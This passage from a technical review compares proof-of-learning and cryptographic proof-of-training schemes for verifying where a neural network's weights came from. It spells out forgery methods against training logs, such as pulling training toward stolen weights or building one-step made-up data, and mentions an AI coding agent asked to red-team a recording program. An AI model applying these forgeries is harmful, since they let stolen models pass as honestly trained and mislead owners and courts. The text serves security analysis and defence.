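Their test uses the fact that an honest update depends on the data, while a forged one depends mainly on the stolen weights. They measure this by the mutual information between the data D and the logged checkpoints T, which is the amount that one reveals about the other. If the noise in each step is independent of the data, they get

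I(D; T) = Σ H(u_j | W_{j−1})

where u_j is the update that the training program produces at checkpoint j, and H is its entropy when the previous weights are known but the data is not. With a tiny learning rate, the update is almost the same whatever the data, so every term is close to zero.

Estimating mutual information for hundreds of thousands of weights is impractical. The verifier instead tries to reconstruct the data:

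1. Choose a stretch of the log and load its first checkpoint.
2. Run the prover's training program from there on a small set of made-up images.
3. Measure how far the result is from the checkpoint at the end of the stretch, and adjust the images to reduce the distance. Repeat this for 300 rounds with different stretches.
4. Train three new networks on the finished images and measure their average accuracy on real pictures.

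The check uses trajectory matching, a technique from research on compressing datasets, and the claimant whose log yields the most accurate networks wins. Zhang's forgers had adjusted pixels in a similar way to make training reach chosen checkpoints.

The group tested four forgeries on three networks, each with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives the accuracy obtained from the honest log divided by the accuracy obtained from the forged one, for the largest sets of made-up images (500 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100):

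| Forgery | Honest accuracy divided by forged accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training with an extra loss term that pulls towards the stolen weights | 1.07 to 1.54 |
| Invented checkpoints with tiny learning rates | 1.19 to 9.0 |
| Checkpoints on a straight line, with no matching data | 1.43 to 10.8 |
| Training backwards from the stolen model with wrong labels | 1.19 to 4.37 |

The honest log won every comparison, though sometimes by only 7 percent, except in tests with 100 images or fewer on CIFAR-10, where at least one forgery beat it on every network tested. The method only ranks rival claims, so it cannot show whether a single log is honest, which a client needs to know when outsourcing training.

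The general description leaves out several attackers. Chang's group assumes that a program without the stolen weights cannot reach the stolen model with less work than honest training. This assumption, together with the one about how much work it takes to find data for a chosen update, excludes a stochastic spoof built from cleverly chosen data. The group also sets aside forgers who invent data and then actually train on it, arguing that they would risk detection for no benefit. It relies on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to catch dishonest starting weights, although Zhang's rank-matched weights pass that test.

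The group concludes that, under its assumptions, honest logs contain more information about the data than logs forged by manipulating the training program. It offers an intuition but no derivation for one step of the argument, that using the stolen weights lowers the entropy of the updates. The theorem also does not show that more information leads to higher accuracy in the verifier's three networks. The group acknowledges that whether the verifier picks the right claimant depends on details such as parameter settings.

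None of the four forgeries was designed to beat this test. A forger who knew about it could train honestly for the first few epochs, when the network learns fastest, and then add the term that pulls the network towards the stolen weights. Many stretches of the log would then contain as much information about the data as stretches of an honest log. This would take more computation than adding the term from the start, but could take far less than training for 200 epochs. The group found that the length of a forged log made little difference to the test.

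### Re-running steps on the trainer's own machine

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a system for developers who want to prove which data a language model learned from, for example to show that they did not train it on test questions. A recording program runs alongside the training on the developer's machine:

1. At each step, the program records a hash of the batch, and short fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's state before and after the update.
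2. It adds the record to a chain in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so that nobody can alter an earlier entry unnoticed.
3. It computes a pseudo-random number from the finished record and a secret. In 1 percent of cases, this number tells the program to re-run the step immediately and compare the results.
4. A verifier later checks the chain and the final model, without re-running any training.

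Because the re-run takes place on the same machine, it doesn't have to allow for different hardware. For a model with two billion weights, the system increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent.

The verifier must have the starting weights and optimizer state, as well as the final model. It must also register each run in advance, so that a developer cannot keep repeating a run until the random checks miss the false steps. The training program can stay secret, but the recording program measures its size, which should prevent a developer from hiding a dataset or a stolen model inside it.

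An attacker may still be able to hide such information in the starting state. An optimizer's state is often as large as the model, so it has room for a complete set of stolen weights, and a short training program could pull the model towards them. Every step would then match its re-run. Liu and Sharma do not claim security against these attacks and assume that the verifier would notice them by inspecting the starting state.

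Random checks can also miss a single large false step. A developer could secretly train a model on forbidden data, record an honest run on permitted data, and switch to the secret model in one step, which the program would have only a 1 percent chance of re-running. Jia and colleagues caught this kind of jump by checking the largest updates, but here the verifier sees only hashes of the fingerprints and cannot tell how large an update was. Liu and Sharma's security bound allows one invalid step to pass with a probability of 99 percent or more. Their experiments spread the altered data evenly through training. With 500 altered steps, the chance of escaping is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent, so detection was nearly certain for amounts of data large enough to poison a model.

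The fingerprint of the weights is the product of each weight matrix and a fixed random matrix with fewer columns. If the random matrix has ten columns, any change to a row of weights that leaves the fingerprint unchanged must alter at least 11 weights in that row. To catch such changes, the program also compares one randomly chosen weight exactly when it re-runs a step. In a model with 100 million weights, the guaranteed chance of catching a hidden change to one row is 0.01 × 11/100,000,000, or about one in a billion per step. The guarantee is stronger for changes that affect many rows, but a developer could change a few rows at a time.

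Liu and Sharma tried to exploit the fingerprint themselves. They altered a finished model with 100 million weights, changing it only in directions that the fingerprint does not measure. In the results they report, the fingerprint still exposed the altered models. These changes would not have affected the fingerprint in exact arithmetic, so rounding errors presumably made them detectable. The security proof, however, assumes exact arithmetic. The final model also has an ordinary hash, which would reveal the substitution. Liu and Sharma did not test hidden changes during training, where that hash gives no protection.

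All of this depends on the recording program running as intended on a machine that the developer controls. The security proof assumes a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly. To save time, the working system instead uses an obfuscated program, which is meant to be too hard to understand or modify. A developer who extracted the program's signing keys could sign a record of training that never took place. Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI coding agent running the model Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a false record that would pass, but it had not succeeded after eight hours. They describe this test as minimal red-teaming and do not claim that the obfuscation is fully secure.

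## What a cryptographic proof of training would and would not have prevented

Liu and Sharma's security proof assumes a cryptographic proof that the recording program ran correctly. Other researchers have built such proofs for the training steps. The prover publishes a short proof that every step followed the training rule, and the verifier checks it within seconds without re-running the training. Such proofs are called succinct, and most are also zero-knowledge, meaning the verifier learns nothing about the weights or data except that the claim is true.

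### Soundness and reductions

A proof system is sound if a prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted. This guarantee usually covers every prover with realistic computing power, whatever method it uses.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, describe a system for proving that somebody fine-tuned a language model correctly. They limit the probability of accepting a wrong computation to

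m·d/|F| + C/|F| + ε_binding

|F| is how many different numbers the proof's arithmetic uses, about 2^254. The verifier asks m rounds of random questions about polynomials of degree at most d, and the prover looks up C values in tables. Even with a million rounds, polynomials of degree 3 and a trillion lookups, the first two terms add up to only about 2^-214.

The last term, ε_binding, is the probability that a prover manages to change data after committing to it. Liao and colleagues handle this term with a reduction, an argument that anyone who could cheat this way could also solve the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible in certain groups. The problem is to find x given g^x. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this in those groups, although anyone can compute g^x from x.

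A simplified commitment shows how the reduction works. The prover commits to two numbers, a and b, by publishing g^a h^b, where nobody knows which power of g equals h. Suppose a cheat could later pass off the same commitment as a different pair, a′ and b′. Then

g^a h^b = g^a′ h^b′, and so h = g^((a − a′)/(b′ − b))

The cheat has now found the power of g that equals h, which is a discrete logarithm. Any method of changing the committed numbers, including one nobody has thought of yet, can therefore also be used to compute discrete logarithms. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete bound of this kind for proofs about language models. The bound is about 127 bits of security, so a forger would need on the order of 2^127 attempts.

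PoL has no comparable argument. Its designers hoped that gradient computation would act like a one-way function, easy to compute but hard to invert. However, even Conjecture 1 covers only forgers who use root finders. According to Fang and colleagues, the designers gave up rigorous guarantees because training is hard to express in a form suitable for cryptographic proofs.

### Why a succinct proof needs no tolerance

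Honest re-runs of a training step differ because the order of addition affects rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding removes the 1, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. In integer arithmetic, both orders give 1.

Proofs of training therefore use whole numbers at a fixed scale. At a scale of 1,000, the prover stores a weight of 1.250 as 1,250, a gradient of 0.237 as 237 and a learning rate of 0.1 as 100. Multiplying the gradient by the learning rate gives 23,700, which the prover divides by 1,000 to return to the original scale. If the training rule says to round down, the result is 23 and the next weight must be 1,227. A log that contains 1,226 is false, even though it differs by only 0.001. The verifier does not need to set a threshold δ, and a forger cannot pass off a false weight as hardware noise.

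However, the prover has to train in this arithmetic from the start, because the checkpoints of an ordinary run would not satisfy the rule exactly. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report that their fixed-point numbers and other approximations increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3 percent.

### How random questions find a single false step

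The verifier also doesn't have to guess which steps to check. Suppose that e_i is the error in step i of a log with 78,000 steps, and that it is zero if the step followed the rule. The verifier picks a random number r and asks for the value of

E(r) = e_1·r + e_2·r² + … + e_78,000·r^78,000

If every step is correct, E(r) is zero for every r. A single wrong step makes E a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 78,000, which is zero for at most 78,000 values of r. Since r is picked at random from 2^254 possible values, the chance that the check misses the error is less than one in 10^71. Re-running randomly chosen steps would usually miss a single false update. The prover must commit to the log before learning r, or it could choose errors that cancel.

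Calculating E(r) directly would require the verifier to repeat all the training. The sumcheck protocol avoids this by reducing a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds, or 17 rounds for 78,000 terms (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026). In each round, the prover sends a small polynomial and the verifier replies with a random number. At the end, the verifier needs the committed data's value at only one random point. Real systems apply the protocol to the multiplications inside each training step, and a single step can contain billions of them.

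Other systems use error-correcting codes. The prover treats d numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and commits to its values at, for example, 8d points. Two different such polynomials agree at fewer than d points, so changing one number changes more than seven-eighths of the values. The probability that forty random queries all miss the changed values is below 2^-120. *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) describes the principle as "local agreement forces global correctness". The analysis is harder when a dishonest prover commits to values that do not come from any such polynomial.

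Either method makes decoys useless because the verifier no longer singles out steps and so does not need to find a representative subset.

### The earlier forgeries against an exact proof

Nobody appears to have tried the published forgeries against a proof of training, but the results follow from the definition of soundness. Suppose the prover claims that each checkpoint follows exactly from the previous one under the stated training rule:

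| Forgery | Would it pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two real logs joined by a jump | No | No training step produces the jump |
| Attack I, one long step with altered images | Not as carried out | The step missed the stolen weights; an exact hit would pass |
| Attacks II and III, altered images and closely spaced checkpoints | No | The steps barely move the weights and do not reach the next checkpoint |
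| Tiny learning rates | No | The steps do not reach the next checkpoint |
| Decoys with made-up updates between them | No | The proof covers the made-up updates too |
| One interval altered to plant a backdoor | No | The altered interval breaks the rule |
| Extra loss term that pulls towards the stolen weights | Only if the prover may choose the training rule | Every step is real |
| Substitute batches in a genuine log | Only if the gradients match exactly | A near match leads to slightly different weights |

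An exact proof stops every structurally correct spoof but no stochastic spoof, and it stops only the forgeries that its claim covers. A proof that covers only the training steps does not verify where the starting weights came from, so a thief could still begin with the rank-matched weights that Zhang and colleagues used, or with the stolen weights. To prevent this, the claim must also cover the computation of the starting weights from a public seed.

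### A true proof about a stolen model

Soundness guarantees that an accepted claim is true, but a thief may be able to make a claim true with very little work. The following example is an original derivation, not a published attack.

A linear model with weights W predicts the number x·W for an input x. If the correct label is y and the loss is ½(x·W − y)², the gradient is (x·W − y)x. A thief who has the stolen weights W_T draws random starting weights W and makes up one training example:

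u = W − W_T

x = u

y = u·W − 1/η

The prediction, u·W, exceeds the label by 1/η. The gradient is therefore u/η, and one training step gives

W − η(u/η) = W − u = W_T

Suppose the stolen weights are (0.9, 0.3), the random start is (0.2, −0.5) and the learning rate is 0.1. The made-up input is (−0.7, −0.8) and its label is −9.74. The model predicts 0.26, which is 10 too high, so the gradient is (−7, −8). One step changes the weights by (0.7, 0.8), which makes them equal to the stolen weights.

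Whole-number arithmetic does not prevent this. If the computer works in binary and η is 1/8, multiplying by 8 and then by 1/8 causes no rounding, provided the numbers fit the available range. The thief calculates the label from the prediction, so any rounding in the prediction affects the label equally.

The thief needs only a few operations per weight, however long the owner trained, and can then produce a valid proof. *ZKBoost* (2026), which describes proofs of training for decision-tree models, gives a standard definition of what such a proof guarantees. The prover must "know" a dataset from which the training algorithm produces the model, and this thief does. The proof is evidence of one way to reach the final weights, whereas PoL requires that no way take less computation than honest training. The proof also does not show who had the model first.

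### What would exclude the one-step forgery

Fixing the learning rate in advance does not help, because the thief can calculate a suitable label for any rate. Requiring a minimum number of steps forces the thief to compute and prove as many steps as an honest prover, but the thief can still claim the stolen model. After reaching W_T, the thief can fill the remaining steps with examples whose labels equal the stolen model's predictions. Their gradients are zero, so the weights don't change.

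Committing to the data is more effective if the prover must do it before the starting weights are set. The made-up input contains the difference between the starting weights and the stolen ones, so a forger needs the starting weights to construct it. Choi and colleagues proposed computing the starting weights from a hash of the data, which makes the forgery circular because the forger would also need the input to compute the weights. The image attacks become circular in the same way.

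For a linear model, however, the thief can avoid this problem by using a different dataset. With a learning rate of 0.01, the thief makes one example for each weight. Its input is 10 in that weight's position and zero everywhere else, and its label is ten times the stolen weight. If the current weight is w and the stolen one is v, the prediction is off by 10(w − v) and the gradient is 100(w − v). The step subtracts w − v, which leaves exactly v. One pass through this dataset produces the stolen model from any starting weights, with the examples in any order. A model with a thousand weights takes a thousand steps, and further passes don't change it.

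The commitment to the data must therefore predate the thief's access to the weights, or the data must come from a source the thief doesn't control. Akgül and colleagues bind their proofs to committed data sources, a public starting model and declared hyperparameters. These conditions rule out both linear forgeries if an outsider can confirm the origin or date of the data. An early date is then the main evidence of ownership.

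Outsourced training is simpler because the client can fix the starting weights, the data and its order, the learning rate and the number of steps before work begins. Then only one final model is correct, and an exact proof shows that the worker has delivered it.

### Why deep networks make the forgery harder

The one-step forgery works because a linear model has one input for each weight, so a single example can produce a gradient in any direction. But a fully connected layer with h units and d inputs has h × d weights, and the gradient from one example is a column of h numbers multiplied by a row of d numbers. This matrix has rank 1, meaning all its rows are multiples of one another. The average gradient over b examples has rank at most b.

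The difference between a random layer and a stolen one usually has the highest possible rank. For a layer with 784 inputs and 100 units, that rank is 100, so a single step with fewer than 100 examples can't turn one layer into the other. A forger who can use many steps can still build up the required rank, but other constraints, such as valid pixel values and layers that affect one another, make the search harder.

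None of this rules out a way to produce a valid proof with less computation than honest training. A verifier who wants to infer honest effort from a proof must still assume that no such shortcut exists. Fang and colleagues called this the cheapness assumption, and nobody has reduced it to a standard cryptographic problem.

### When a stated assumption fails

Cryptographic assumptions can also turn out to be false. At the CRYPTO 2023 conference, Lai and Malavolta proposed a proof of sequential work, which is meant to show that somebody performed T computations one after another. Using more processors should not produce the proof faster. The honest prover applies a hash function T times, each time to the previous result. The hash is based on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which cryptographers hope will resist quantum computers.

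Lai and Malavolta assumed that solving a certain chain of T linear equations with fairly small numbers takes time roughly proportional to T, even with many processors. Within a year, Peikert and Tang (2024) disproved this in *Cryptanalysis of Lattice-Based Sequentiality Assumptions and Proofs of Sequential Work*. Their attack repeatedly halves the chain, works on the parts in parallel and combines the results. A chain of a million links takes about 20 rounds of combining instead of a million consecutive hashes.

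The attack exploits a gap much like the one left by PoL's loose threshold. An honest solution contains only tiny numbers, but the protocol enlarges them as it compresses the solution, so the verifier has to accept larger ones. Peikert and Tang found solutions larger than honest ones but still within the assumption's limit. They found no fast way to produce solutions as small as the honest ones. They broke two slight variants of the protocol, not the original exactly as written. One variant differed only in an arbitrary choice and had essentially the same security proof.

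This failure was easier to interpret than PoL's. Lai and Malavolta had stated their assumption as a mathematical problem, so others could attack it without first building the protocol. Disproving it showed which security proof had relied on a false assumption and suggested a weaker assumption that might still hold. The groups that attacked PoL had to train networks and forge logs, and then disagreed about whether the checkpoint interval, the threshold or the hardware had made the test unfair.

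Some assumptions behind current succinct proofs have also failed. In November 2025, Crites and Stewart's *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* disproved several conjectures about error-correcting codes. Designers had relied on them to justify the security and efficiency of many proof systems, including how few queries a verifier needs. These systems now need more queries or a different argument. The commitments that Liao's and Liang's groups use instead assume that discrete logarithms are hard to compute, but a sufficiently large quantum computer could compute them.

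Liao and colleagues also use the Fiat–Shamir transform, which replaces the verifier's random questions with the output of a hash function so that the prover can create the proof alone. Their security argument treats this output as perfectly random. The transform is known to fail in contrived cases. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, wrote that a new result rules out general proofs of its security, but that whether such attacks can be extended to natural situations is a separate question.

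### What proofs of training cost

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, an early system for deep networks. Kaizen proves each training step and combines the proofs into one that is about 1.4 megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to check, regardless of the length of the run. The first version needed 22 minutes per step to produce the proof for VGG-11, an image network with 10 million weights, using batches of 16 images. Liang and colleagues give a later figure of 882 seconds per step. At that speed, proving 78,000 steps would take more than two years.

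Researchers have since reduced the time per step. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) proved the training of a recurrent network that processes text one character at a time. Others have proved low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves a language model's original weights unchanged.

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues, later figure | 10 million weights | Full training | 882 seconds |
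| Li and Fan | 12 million weights | Full training | 70 seconds |
| Liao and colleagues | 3 to 13 billion weights | LoRA, one example per step | 122 to 249 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | Size not reported | LoRA, 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds |

These times come from different hardware and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Liao's figures also exclude another 156 to 554 seconds for commitments. The times are already usable for fine-tuning. A thousand steps would take between about five hours at 17 seconds each and almost three days at 249 seconds each, not counting commitments.

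Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a LoRA step takes about a thousand times as long as performing it. The proof is slow partly because processors built for AI multiply 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one step for a model with seven billion weights used 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, though not all at once. If the same ratio applied to full training, proving a one-month run on the same hardware would take about 83 years.

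Liang and colleagues avoid most of this work by proving how well a finished model performs. The trainer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses test passages, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. They estimate from separate measurements of the main operations that this takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, regardless of how long training took. A thief with a stolen copy could prove the same score, so this method cannot replace PoL.

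### The case for heuristic checks

For large training runs, the realistic choice may be between a heuristic check and no check. OVIG and Choi's memorization tests add relatively little computation. When a cryptographic proof would increase computation a thousandfold, a client might reasonably accept a heuristic check that catches most of the cheating it is likely to face.

Other approaches require trust instead. Xia and colleagues note that secure hardware depends on its manufacturer, and that comparing several providers' results requires at least one of them to be honest. They say re-running checkpoints takes little compute but gives only statistical guarantees.

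A statistical guarantee can be enough for outsourced training, where penalties can make cheating unprofitable. It is less suitable for a court deciding who owns a model, because one successful forgery could lead the court to award the model to the thief.

A system can also combine exact proofs with random checks. In VeriML, an earlier system described by Liao and colleagues, the provider commits to the intermediate states of training and later proves only a random selection of steps. This removes the tolerance without requiring a proof of the whole run, though VeriML supports only linear models and shallow networks. Like random re-runs, it would probably miss a single false step.
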